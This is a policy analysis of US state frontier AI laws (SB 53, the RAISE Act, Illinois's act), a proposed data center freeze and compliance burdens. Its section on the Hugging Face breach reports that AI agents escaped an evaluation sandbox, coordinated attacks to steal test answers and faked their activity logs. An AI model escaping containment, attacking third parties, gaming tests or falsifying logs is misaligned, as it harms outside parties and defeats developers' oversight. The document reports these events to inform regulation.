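The case for a freeze until AI is regulated usually depends on the freeze slowing AI down, and critics disagree with each other about whether it would. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, oppose the federal bill because they think "pausing data centers is pausing AI." Many people who fear advanced AI oppose the bill because they think it would not slow AI down.

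Purser calls the plan a "double-bank shot", after the billiards stroke. It regulates buildings to limit computing power, and limits computing power to hold back what models can do. For models to end up safer, five things have to be true:

1. The developer cannot get the same capacity somewhere else.
2. It takes the shortage out of training, not out of service to customers.
3. Better algorithms do not make up for the missing computing power.
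4. Researchers or legislators use the extra time to make AI safer.
5. Less careful developers do not catch up in the meantime.

The first assumption fails for most state and local action. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centers elsewhere. A national freeze would do more. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, offers a guess that a year-long freeze might delay the most capable models by months. Both figures are rough, but the gap between them is large enough to matter.

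Even a national freeze on new capacity might take a long time to limit training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 1,000 megawatts of capacity and uses 200 for training and 800 for serving customers. Each new generation of models needs twice as much training capacity as the last. If the total stays at 1,000, the next generation takes 400 and leaves 600 for customers. The one after that takes 800 and leaves 200, a quarter of what customers had at first. The third needs 1,600 and is the first that does not fit. In practice the developer would feel the shortage sooner, because customers' fees help pay for training.

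Better algorithms could postpone that point. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, argue that existing data centers could run ever more powerful models. They note that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, may have cost about $43,000, while training an equivalent now costs about $73. But the comparison is in dollars, so it also reflects cheaper and faster chips. A freeze that covered upgrades would slow the spread of those chips, but not work on algorithms.

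The freeze would therefore make capacity scarce enough to slow frontier training if it were national, covered upgrades, kept chips from going abroad and lasted for several generations of models. A local government could also have a real effect by blocking one of the few campuses where developers train frontier models. Masley estimates that there are perhaps a dozen such campuses and knows of none that opponents have blocked.

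A weaker freeze would mainly raise the price of computing capacity. A comment in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool* compares this capacity to housing, where rising rents push out the poorest tenants first. Frontier developers can outbid almost anyone, so universities and startups would run short first. Masley considers this a bad trade for safety, because the public would have less access to AI while the models kept improving.

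A delay would also carry risks. A reader of the LessWrong essay warns of an overhang, in which developers improve their algorithms during the freeze and then apply them to a sudden supply of new chips. The benefit of a delay depends on how Congress and safety researchers use it.

A freeze could also work without slowing any training run, because companies that badly want to build might accept federal testing of their models in exchange for permission to resume construction. But the Sanders bill sets so many other conditions that this deal would be hard to reach. A developer that accepted testing would still have to wait for Congress to deal with job losses, wealth sharing and electricity bills. Its lobbyists might find it easier to seek a repeal, which a later Congress could pass without meeting any of the conditions.

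### Divisions among safety advocates

AI safety advocates mostly doubt that a freeze on data centers would make AI safe. Leahy and Alfour call a national ban "unilateral disarmament" and want an international prohibition on superintelligence, with mutual inspection. PauseAI, a protest group, tries to keep its message focused on extinction. An organizer writes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI.

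They disagree more about whether to ally with data center opponents. In *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a safety advocate does not support a moratorium as good policy but would tolerate parts of one to strengthen the opposition to AI companies and influence it. A reader of Purser's essay similarly thinks the Sanders bill could introduce people worried about jobs or the environment to AI's larger risks.

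The LessWrong essay on the bill predicts that the alliance will backfire by tying AI safety to weak environmental arguments and left-wing politics. Masley fears that voters will treat a moratorium as the toughest position on AI, and that politicians who support one will feel no need to regulate models. The labor journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of extinction, in turn, alienates some people on the labor left.

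Sanders has since proposed regulating models directly. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety rules, and require federal approval before companies deploy such systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill's supporters include current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026).

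## Do California's safety laws change what developers do?

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is the country's oldest frontier AI safety law, so its record is the best available evidence of whether a state can change how companies build and release models. The law requires developers to publish safety plans, but the largest ones were mostly doing so already. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, state officials concluded that the law did not require a report.

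### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Mission Local, it would have made frontier developers determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and maintain a kill switch. OpenAI opposed it, and eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical".

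The bill passed both chambers, but Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024, arguing that it would curtail innovation, CalMatters reported. In his veto message, which appears in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he also objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models, so that objection cannot explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. A more likely reason is that SB 53 requires much less of developers.

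In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow the advice that Bommasani and colleagues had given Newsom a month earlier, according to Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

By then the bill had lost several of its stronger provisions. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed most reportable incidents to those causing actual harm. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, redirected incident reports from the attorney general to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and dropped a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down. Winshell (2025), in *California's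 AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

### What SB 53 requires

The law has four main reporting duties, along with protections for employees who report dangers:

| Duty | Developers covered | Timing | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large | Review every year | The public |
| Release report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Before releasing a new or substantially changed model | The public |
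| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that only five to eight companies are large enough for all four, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

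A safety framework is a company's plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and for protecting the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. SB 53 sets no standard for any of this. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A company could therefore comply by publishing a weak plan, but it must follow the plan it publishes.

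A release report describes what a model can do, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers add the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. These public reports don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so the law separately requires summaries about internal use to be sent to the state. But a developer must summarize only the assessments it has made. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that rules of this kind can reward a company for assessing less, unless they also set a minimum standard for assessments.

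The California Legislature requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized summary each year, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

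The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company that barely qualifies as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, that is about 18 hours of sales. For one with $50 billion, it is about ten minutes. If following its own framework delayed the bigger company's next release by a week and cost it 1% of that week's sales, it would lose about $9.6 million, nearly ten times the maximum penalty for one violation.

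The attorney general could count several violations. A company caught breaking its own safety plan would also face bad publicity and possibly stricter laws, which probably matter more to the richest developers than the fine.

### Safety frameworks before and after the law

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the state emergency office's page for submitting reports, acknowledges that major developers had made publishing frameworks an industry best practice before SB 53, though some reported too little or too inconsistently. According to Brookings, Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it matched what the company was already doing.

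The evidence on whether SB 53 has made companies' safety promises last longer is discouraging. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in its most recent index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers, KQED reported in July 2026. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change, so the state cannot hold the company to its earlier promise.

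Within weeks of the law taking effect, critics alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the precautions that OpenAI's framework required for a model with that risk rating. According to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, OpenAI's defense was that the criteria were ambiguous. Calvin's criticism appears in a blog post, Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). No public ruling has settled the question. The dispute shows how the law could make frameworks less useful, since a company's lawyers will prefer vague promises if precise ones create legal risk that vagueness helps defend against.

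There is one possible example of a framework restraining a developer. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that it paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls. This is how a framework should work, and SB 53 makes following one compulsory. But OpenAI made the announcement less than a month after admitting that its models had attacked another company, so it had good reason to pause even without a law.

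### The Hugging Face breach

In June and July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only route out was a service that fetched software packages. AI agents built on the models exploited an unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack.

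Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, explain why that was at least arguable. Of the four kinds of incident that developers must report, three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The only other kind is a model deceiving its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Even then, the developer must report it only if both of these are true:

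- The deception happened outside an evaluation designed to produce it.
- It showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

KQED read the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the exclusion probably did not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a set task and did not plan for an attack on a real company. They were less sure that the models had deceived OpenAI. They thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

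New evidence has strengthened the case for reporting since Snow testified. In late August, the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks very much like deceiving the developer. Whether the breach showed an increased catastrophic risk is still open to argument. Hundreds of agents had carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, a kind of incident that SB 53's definition covers, but the harm fell far short of the definition's thresholds.

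The state would not have learned much from a report anyway. The report could have left out how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI voluntarily let METR and Redwood investigate. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had detected irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

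Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents similar to the breach, and these did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the breach, and Calvin says the bill could have led to mandatory audits by then. The audit argument is persuasive because an independent auditor might have asked about the irregularities in May. A kill switch would probably not have helped, because Hugging Face had already ended the attack by the time OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

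### Investigations under other laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted against AI developers since SB 53 took effect, though no penalty under that law has become public. In January 2026, his office sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualized images generated by its chatbot, Grok, a matter unrelated to catastrophic risk. In February, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that he was also creating an AI accountability program.

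Bonta has also opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, says he is watching whether AI companies comply with consumer protection, data security and other general laws. His 2025 agreement with OpenAI, which requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, may give him more power over the company than SB 53 does.

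Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over the same breach. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, had already joined other states in a letter demanding answers from the company (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A state evidently does not need to host a frontier developer to demand information from one. But subpoenas like Marshall's come after something has gone wrong, whereas SB 53 is supposed to give officials information earlier.

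### Do California's rules apply everywhere?

Brookings expects SB 53 to have a California effect because most major AI companies operate in the state. The prediction is reasonable, but it needs to be tested separately for each of the law's duties.

People in every state can read the published frameworks and benefit from precautions taken during training. But incident reports and internal-use summaries go confidentially to a single office in California, so other states get this information only if California shares it or they pass their own laws.

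Even when a developer follows a practice nationally, California may not be the cause. The California effect explains the practice only if the company adopted it because of SB 53 and then followed it elsewhere. Anthropic's framework does not meet this condition because Anthropic had one before the law. A developer that published little before 2026 and has its headquarters in another state would be a much better test case. SpaceXAI is in Texas, so if it published a detailed new framework and applied the same rules to its data centers in Tennessee, that would be fairly good evidence for the California effect.

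### The return of audits and kill switches

In 2026, Newsom signed two laws that start to address SB 53's dependence on what companies say about themselves, though neither requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organizations to assess AI models for safety. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that assessment is voluntary, but that a company later sued over harm from its AI can use the assessment as evidence. An assessment is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. The state must publish its criteria for approving these organizations by May 1, 2027. AB 1405 creates a mandatory registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, starting in 2029.

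The breaches that summer pushed Newsom to go further. On September 18, he issued Executive Order N-9-26, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the kill switch, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order told agencies to speed up work on the two auditing laws and gave them until mid-November to recommend new rules. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced their recommendations on November 18:

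- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Companies would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.
- They would report more kinds of incidents and prepare ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, which it describes as a model designing its own successor without human input.

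These rules would change how companies work far more than SB 53 does. A developer that failed an outside test could not simply rewrite its framework. The rules would also weaken California's best argument against a single national rule, which is that SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

The cap on recursive self-improvement would be difficult to define. If it covered only systems that work "without human input", a company might escape it by having one engineer approve each step. A broader definition could catch ordinary programming, since AI already helps to write software. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But the governor's office describes it as a power to impose a cap, which the state could hold for years without using.

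So far, these are only recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation and said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless legislators made it effective immediately, which requires a two-thirds vote.

The state will also need people who can use the information it demands. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report with Ziosi and others, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Reviewing outside tests and deciding when a model is dangerous enough to shut down would take a much larger staff.

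### Shutting down a computer in another state

A California shutdown order would have to apply to companies, because most of the computers are outside the state. California officials cannot switch off Anthropic's largest data center in Indiana themselves. They could order the company's executives in San Francisco to stop the model, and its engineers could do that remotely. If the company refused, the state could seek penalties and court orders against it in California. It would normally need Indiana's help only to have the equipment there seized or disconnected.

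The order would be less effective against SpaceXAI, because California would have jurisdiction over fewer of its people and assets. The state could threaten the company's sales to Californians, but SpaceXAI could stop serving them and keep running the model for everyone else.

A developer also cannot shut down other people's copies of a model once it has released the weights for anyone to download. A model that copied itself onto stolen computers would pose the same problem. An earlier version of SB 53 addressed shutdowns only for models under the developer's own control, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

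Speed is a bigger difficulty. The attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. California's current law gives developers 15 days to report most qualifying incidents, and this attack did not qualify. A shutdown power would be useless if officials learned about the emergency after it was over. The state would need either an immediate warning from the company or staff already watching the model, plus someone available at any hour with the authority to act.

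The order could also cut off hospitals and businesses in every other state, so its constitutionality is much less certain than SB 53's. A narrower order to stop an internal test would affect few customers and might be more useful, since OpenAI's agents escaped during such a test.

### Ballot initiatives

California's voters can pass laws directly, bypassing the legislature and the governor's veto. The most ambitious such proposal for frontier developers was Initiative 25-0034, which would have created an independent California AI Safety Commission with authority to regulate them. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's nonpartisan adviser, reviewed the initiative's cost in January. The commission does not exist. Moses surveyed the state's AI safety laws two weeks after the November election and listed only SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405.

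Unlike SB 53, the initiative would have applied only to companies that conduct substantial AI research and development in California, so a developer might have escaped it by moving its researchers out of the state.

An initiative can influence legislation without passing, because companies may accept a bill to avoid a ballot measure whose terms they can't negotiate. California's 2018 consumer privacy law came about this way, after the sponsors of an initiative agreed to withdraw it. There is no comparable sign that the proposed AI commission led developers to make concessions. The Hugging Face breach seems to have influenced developers more. OpenAI had fought SB 1047, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen SB 53.

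### What evidence would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a decision that a developer made differently because of the law. Internal documents might show that a company delayed a release, added a test or restricted a model because its lawyers said the framework required it. Bonta's investigation could uncover such documents, although companies would probably fight to keep them private.

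Researchers could also compare each company's published framework and release reports from before January 2026 with later ones. The comparison would be most useful for developers that used to publish little, since the law could have changed their practices the most. More specific promises that outsiders could check would be better evidence of change than longer documents, which would prove little by themselves.

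The emergency office's first annual summary, due in 2027, will provide only limited evidence. A count of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies failed to report incidents, or that the legal definition of an incident was too narrow. Comparing the count with incidents that companies or journalists have made public would help distinguish these explanations, but the office's data will be anonymous, so outsiders may be unable to match the two sets of incidents. An independent auditor with access to both the state's reports and the companies' own records could match them.

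A successful enforcement case would show whether a published safety plan binds the developer that wrote it. SB 53 would have had a clear effect if the attorney general proved that a developer had ignored its framework and the company then changed its testing. But the company could instead pay a $1 million penalty and rewrite the framework in vaguer language, in which case the law would have made oversight worse.

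## Do the states' laws converge or conflict?

A developer that has written a safety plan to comply with California's law will soon have to comply with New York's and Illinois's laws as well. For now this mostly means extra paperwork. The three laws share most of their wording, and no difference between them forces a company to break one law to obey another. That could change if California adopts the binding safety standards that its governor's office proposed in November 2026.

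Law firms describe the same statutes in opposite ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois has added to an "emerging patchwork". Both can be right, because compatible laws can still require a company to complete separate forms for each state.

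### How New York and Illinois copied California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started out tougher than SB 53. The version legislators passed in 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It covered models whose training used more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

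Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that she approved it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments she signed in March 2026 cut the fines by 90%, adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and delayed the law until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

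Legislators did this by repealing the original text and replacing it with text taken largely from SB 53. They even copied the opening statement of purpose. The bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January lists wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI for New Yorkers, just as SB 53 does for Californians.

Illinois followed in July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Dougherty (2026) reported that the act's sponsors wanted a national standard led by states, and that legislators estimated the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed this one. The startup advocacy group Engine says in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that OpenAI described the approach as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the whole market.

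Illinois also allows only the state to regulate frontier models. Chicago therefore has less room to regulate them than San Francisco does, since California's SB 53 overrides only local rules on catastrophic risk. New York's law does not bar local rules.

### The three laws compared

| | California | New York | Illinois | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Identical |
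| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same | Identical |
| Public documents | Safety framework and release reports | Same, but the framework must be "in detail" | Same, with some summaries machine-readable | Stricter but compatible |
| Confidential documents | Summaries of risks from internal use | Same, but the state must agree to any schedule other than quarterly | Largely the same as California | Stricter but compatible |
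| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee | Stricter but compatible |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Stricter but compatible |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | Same | Same | Identical |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year | Stricter but compatible |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | Stricter but compatible |
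| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | Separate but compatible |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Identical |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits | Compatible |

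None of the differences in the table prevents a developer from complying with all of the laws. New York's law also exempts universities' academic research and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Neither limit is likely to exempt a large company that sells nationwide.

California and New York word their framework requirements slightly differently, which could matter even though Morrison Foerster calls the required frameworks identical. California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A vague framework might therefore pass in California and fail in New York. A company will probably publish one framework for the whole country, so New York's wording could correct this weakness in SB 53 if New York enforces it.

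The biggest addition is Illinois's annual audit. A large developer must hire an outside firm with no financial interest in it to report whether the developer substantially met its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions for trade secrets and security. The auditor checks whether the developer kept its promises, so a developer with an undemanding framework could get an excellent report.

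Even so, if an auditor in Illinois found that a developer had skipped a test it had promised, California's attorney general could use the published finding as a lead. From 2028, one broken promise could violate all three states' laws. The maximum penalties across the three states would total $3 million for first violations and $7 million for later ones, which is still very little for the richest developers.

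### One incident, five notices

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, a developer learns that one of its frontier models has escaped its control and disabled equipment at hospitals in California, New York and Illinois. Several patients are hurt and others are in immediate danger. Loss of control that causes bodily injury is a reportable incident in all three states, so the company owes these notices:

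| Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An appropriate law enforcement or public safety agency | 9 a.m. on Tuesday, March 2 |
| New York's frontier AI office | 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4 |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4 |
| Illinois attorney general | 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday, March 16 |

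The company would need to make more than one filing, but it could probably use the same document for each. Each state requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, and the reporting systems must also record whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The company could send the same page to all four state offices on Thursday, though it could legally wait another 12 days to file with California. The 24-hour rule has the same wording in each law, so a single call to the right agency might satisfy all three laws, but with hospitals in three states the company would be wise to make several calls.

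The company would owe the same notices even if all the injured patients were in Texas, because the duty depends on whether the law covers the model, not on where the harm occurs. Three states would then receive a report, while Texas might receive none.

New York and Illinois copied the definition of a reportable incident in California's SB 53, including its gaps. By the reasoning of California's emergency office, none of the three laws would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, which makes their uniformity less useful.

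### Accepting federal compliance

None of the three laws accepts a report to another state in place of the one it requires. All three let developers comply by following a suitable federal rule, but on different terms.

In California and New York, a federal rule can replace the state's incident reporting duty if the rule is about as strict. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls New York's version a federal reciprocity provision. New York still requires companies to send it a copy of each report when they file it with the federal government. In Illinois, a federal rule could replace more of the state's law, but only if it also required outside audits about as strict as the state's own.

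A new federal rule might therefore simplify reporting in some states and not others. If Congress gave developers ten days to report an incident, California could accept the federal rule because its own deadline is 15 days. New York, whose deadline is 72 hours, would have trouble treating the federal rule as equivalent. If Congress chose 72 hours but required no audits, New York could accept the rule, but Illinois could not because it requires audits.

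### What the bill counts include

Opponents of state regulation cite more than 1,000 state AI bills, on subjects ranging from hiring software to deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).

Counts differ mainly because trackers include different bills. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts bills about AI in general. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count that covers only bills about the private sector. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) is narrower still, focusing on bills likely to create direct duties for companies. For 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives a New York University center's count of enacted laws, while Longterm Wiki cites MultiState's count of bills.

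| Source and period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState, 2024 | 634 | 99 |
| MultiState, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| National Conference of State Legislatures, 2025 | 589 | Not given |
| Future of Privacy Forum, 2025 | 210 | 20 (includes bills awaiting signature) |
| Brennen, 2025 | Not given | 159 |
| MultiState, to March 2026 | 1,561 | Not given |
| Brennen, to July 1, 2026 | Not given | 109 |

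Very few of these laws concern frontier developers. Brennen identifies only two of the 159 enacted in 2025, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, that require frontier developers to manage and report catastrophic risks. In the first half of 2026, New York amended the RAISE Act, Connecticut protected whistleblowers at frontier developers but imposed none of the other duties, and the Illinois bill was still awaiting Pritzker's signature. By comparison, states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots in the same six months.

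The law firm Epstein Becker Green, in its *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026), tells companies to plan for "50 different regulatory frameworks". Its tracker groups laws into general, health care and employment categories, so the advice may suit a national employer or hospital chain. But a frontier developer has three frameworks to follow on catastrophic risk.

Some of the other laws do affect frontier developers, because these companies also run popular chatbots. These laws differ more from state to state. Brennen found that Republican-backed chatbot bills were more likely to require strong age checks and parental oversight. California's new law on chatbots and minors requires child safety audits and lets harmed children sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A company could comply with the strictest state's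 law by checking every user's age, but people in other states would then have to prove their age because of a law their own legislators had not passed.

Employment laws usually apply to someone other than the frontier developer. California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Newsom signed in September 2026, stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. It applies to OpenAI as an employer but does not regulate how OpenAI trains its models. Colorado has cut back its broad law on algorithmic discrimination. Deepfake laws can apply to a developer whose product makes the images, and California sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over Grok. But these laws have little to do with the differences between SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

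### What compliance costs

The available estimates of what it costs to comply with the frontier laws are weak, and none records what a developer actually spent. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* estimates that complying with the RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. The figures come from several leading language models that were asked to read the bill and estimate the hours. They also predate the amendments that brought New York's law closer to California's.

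Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, tried the method on a federal proposal to make developers of advanced models report every quarter. The Commerce Department expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours per company for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Estimates that differ fourfold on one rule are a poor basis for policy, though the official figure was also disputed by trade groups, who thought it was much too low. Rinehart called all such estimates "heroic".

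Even the highest estimate for New York, 2,810 hours, is small for the companies that the law mainly covers. At the hourly wage of $100.61 that Rinehart's article gives for lawyers, those hours would cost about $283,000, which is less than 0.06% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Outside lawyers would charge several times more, and the figure leaves out management time and any delay to a release. But the cost would have to be many times higher to matter much to OpenAI or Google.

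The multibillion-dollar estimates come from other kinds of law. California's official analysis of its privacy rules assumed that a risk assessment would take each business 120 hours and cost it $6,768, or $354 million in the first year for all 52,326 businesses. By comparison, if eight large frontier developers each spent $283,000, the total would be about $2.3 million.

The New York and Illinois laws may cost developers more because of fees that AEI's estimate leaves out. Both states charge large developers for administering the laws. If New York's office cost $4 million a year and eight developers paid equal shares, for example, each would owe $500,000 a year, more than the paperwork costs in AEI's highest estimate. Auditors in Illinois will also charge fees, which could exceed both the state's charge and the paperwork costs.

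### How the laws could come apart

Illinois chose California's version over a different template. A rival bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, combined duties on frontier models with duties on chatbots used by children. A Utah bill, summarized in WritingPartners' *H.B. 286 Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), also called for "public safety and child protection plans". Each new state that chooses California's version makes it harder for the next one to justify writing a different law, especially if the companies have already endorsed the existing text.

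But the laws can diverge after enactment. New York's office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, without another vote in the legislature. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025). If California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations and the others did not, SB 53 would no longer cover a company whose largest model used 5 × 10^26, but the company would still have to comply in New York and Illinois.

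California's proposed binding standards would be a much bigger change. Disclosure duties rarely conflict, because a company can usually publish more, but standards for the model itself can conflict if one state requires what another forbids. For example, no single model could comply with both states' laws if California made developers remove dangerous biology from their training data and another state, hoping to help its drug companies, required models sold there to learn from the complete scientific literature.

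That example is invented, and most strict standards would probably add to one another rather than conflict. If California and New York each required a six-week safety test before release, a developer could run both tests at once and delay release by six weeks. The delay would be twelve weeks if New York insisted on testing the version that California had already approved. The states could avoid this by accepting each other's tests, but that would require a kind of clause that all three laws now lack.

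Audits will be an early test of whether the states can cooperate. Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028, and California's registry of AI auditors opens a year later. If the two states' standards for auditors match, one firm can work under both. The states would still have to agree on what auditors examine, because Illinois's audits check whether developers keep their promises, while California's voluntary assessments under SB 813 examine the model's safety.

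Official incident reports will soon help show whether the states apply their identical definitions in the same way. California's first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, but it will cover a period before the other two laws took effect. The first year for which all three states can be compared is 2027, and Illinois does not have to publish until January 2029. Since the states define incidents the same way and cover nearly the same models, their counts for that year should be almost equal. If New York counted six incidents and California two, companies or officials would be interpreting the definition differently.

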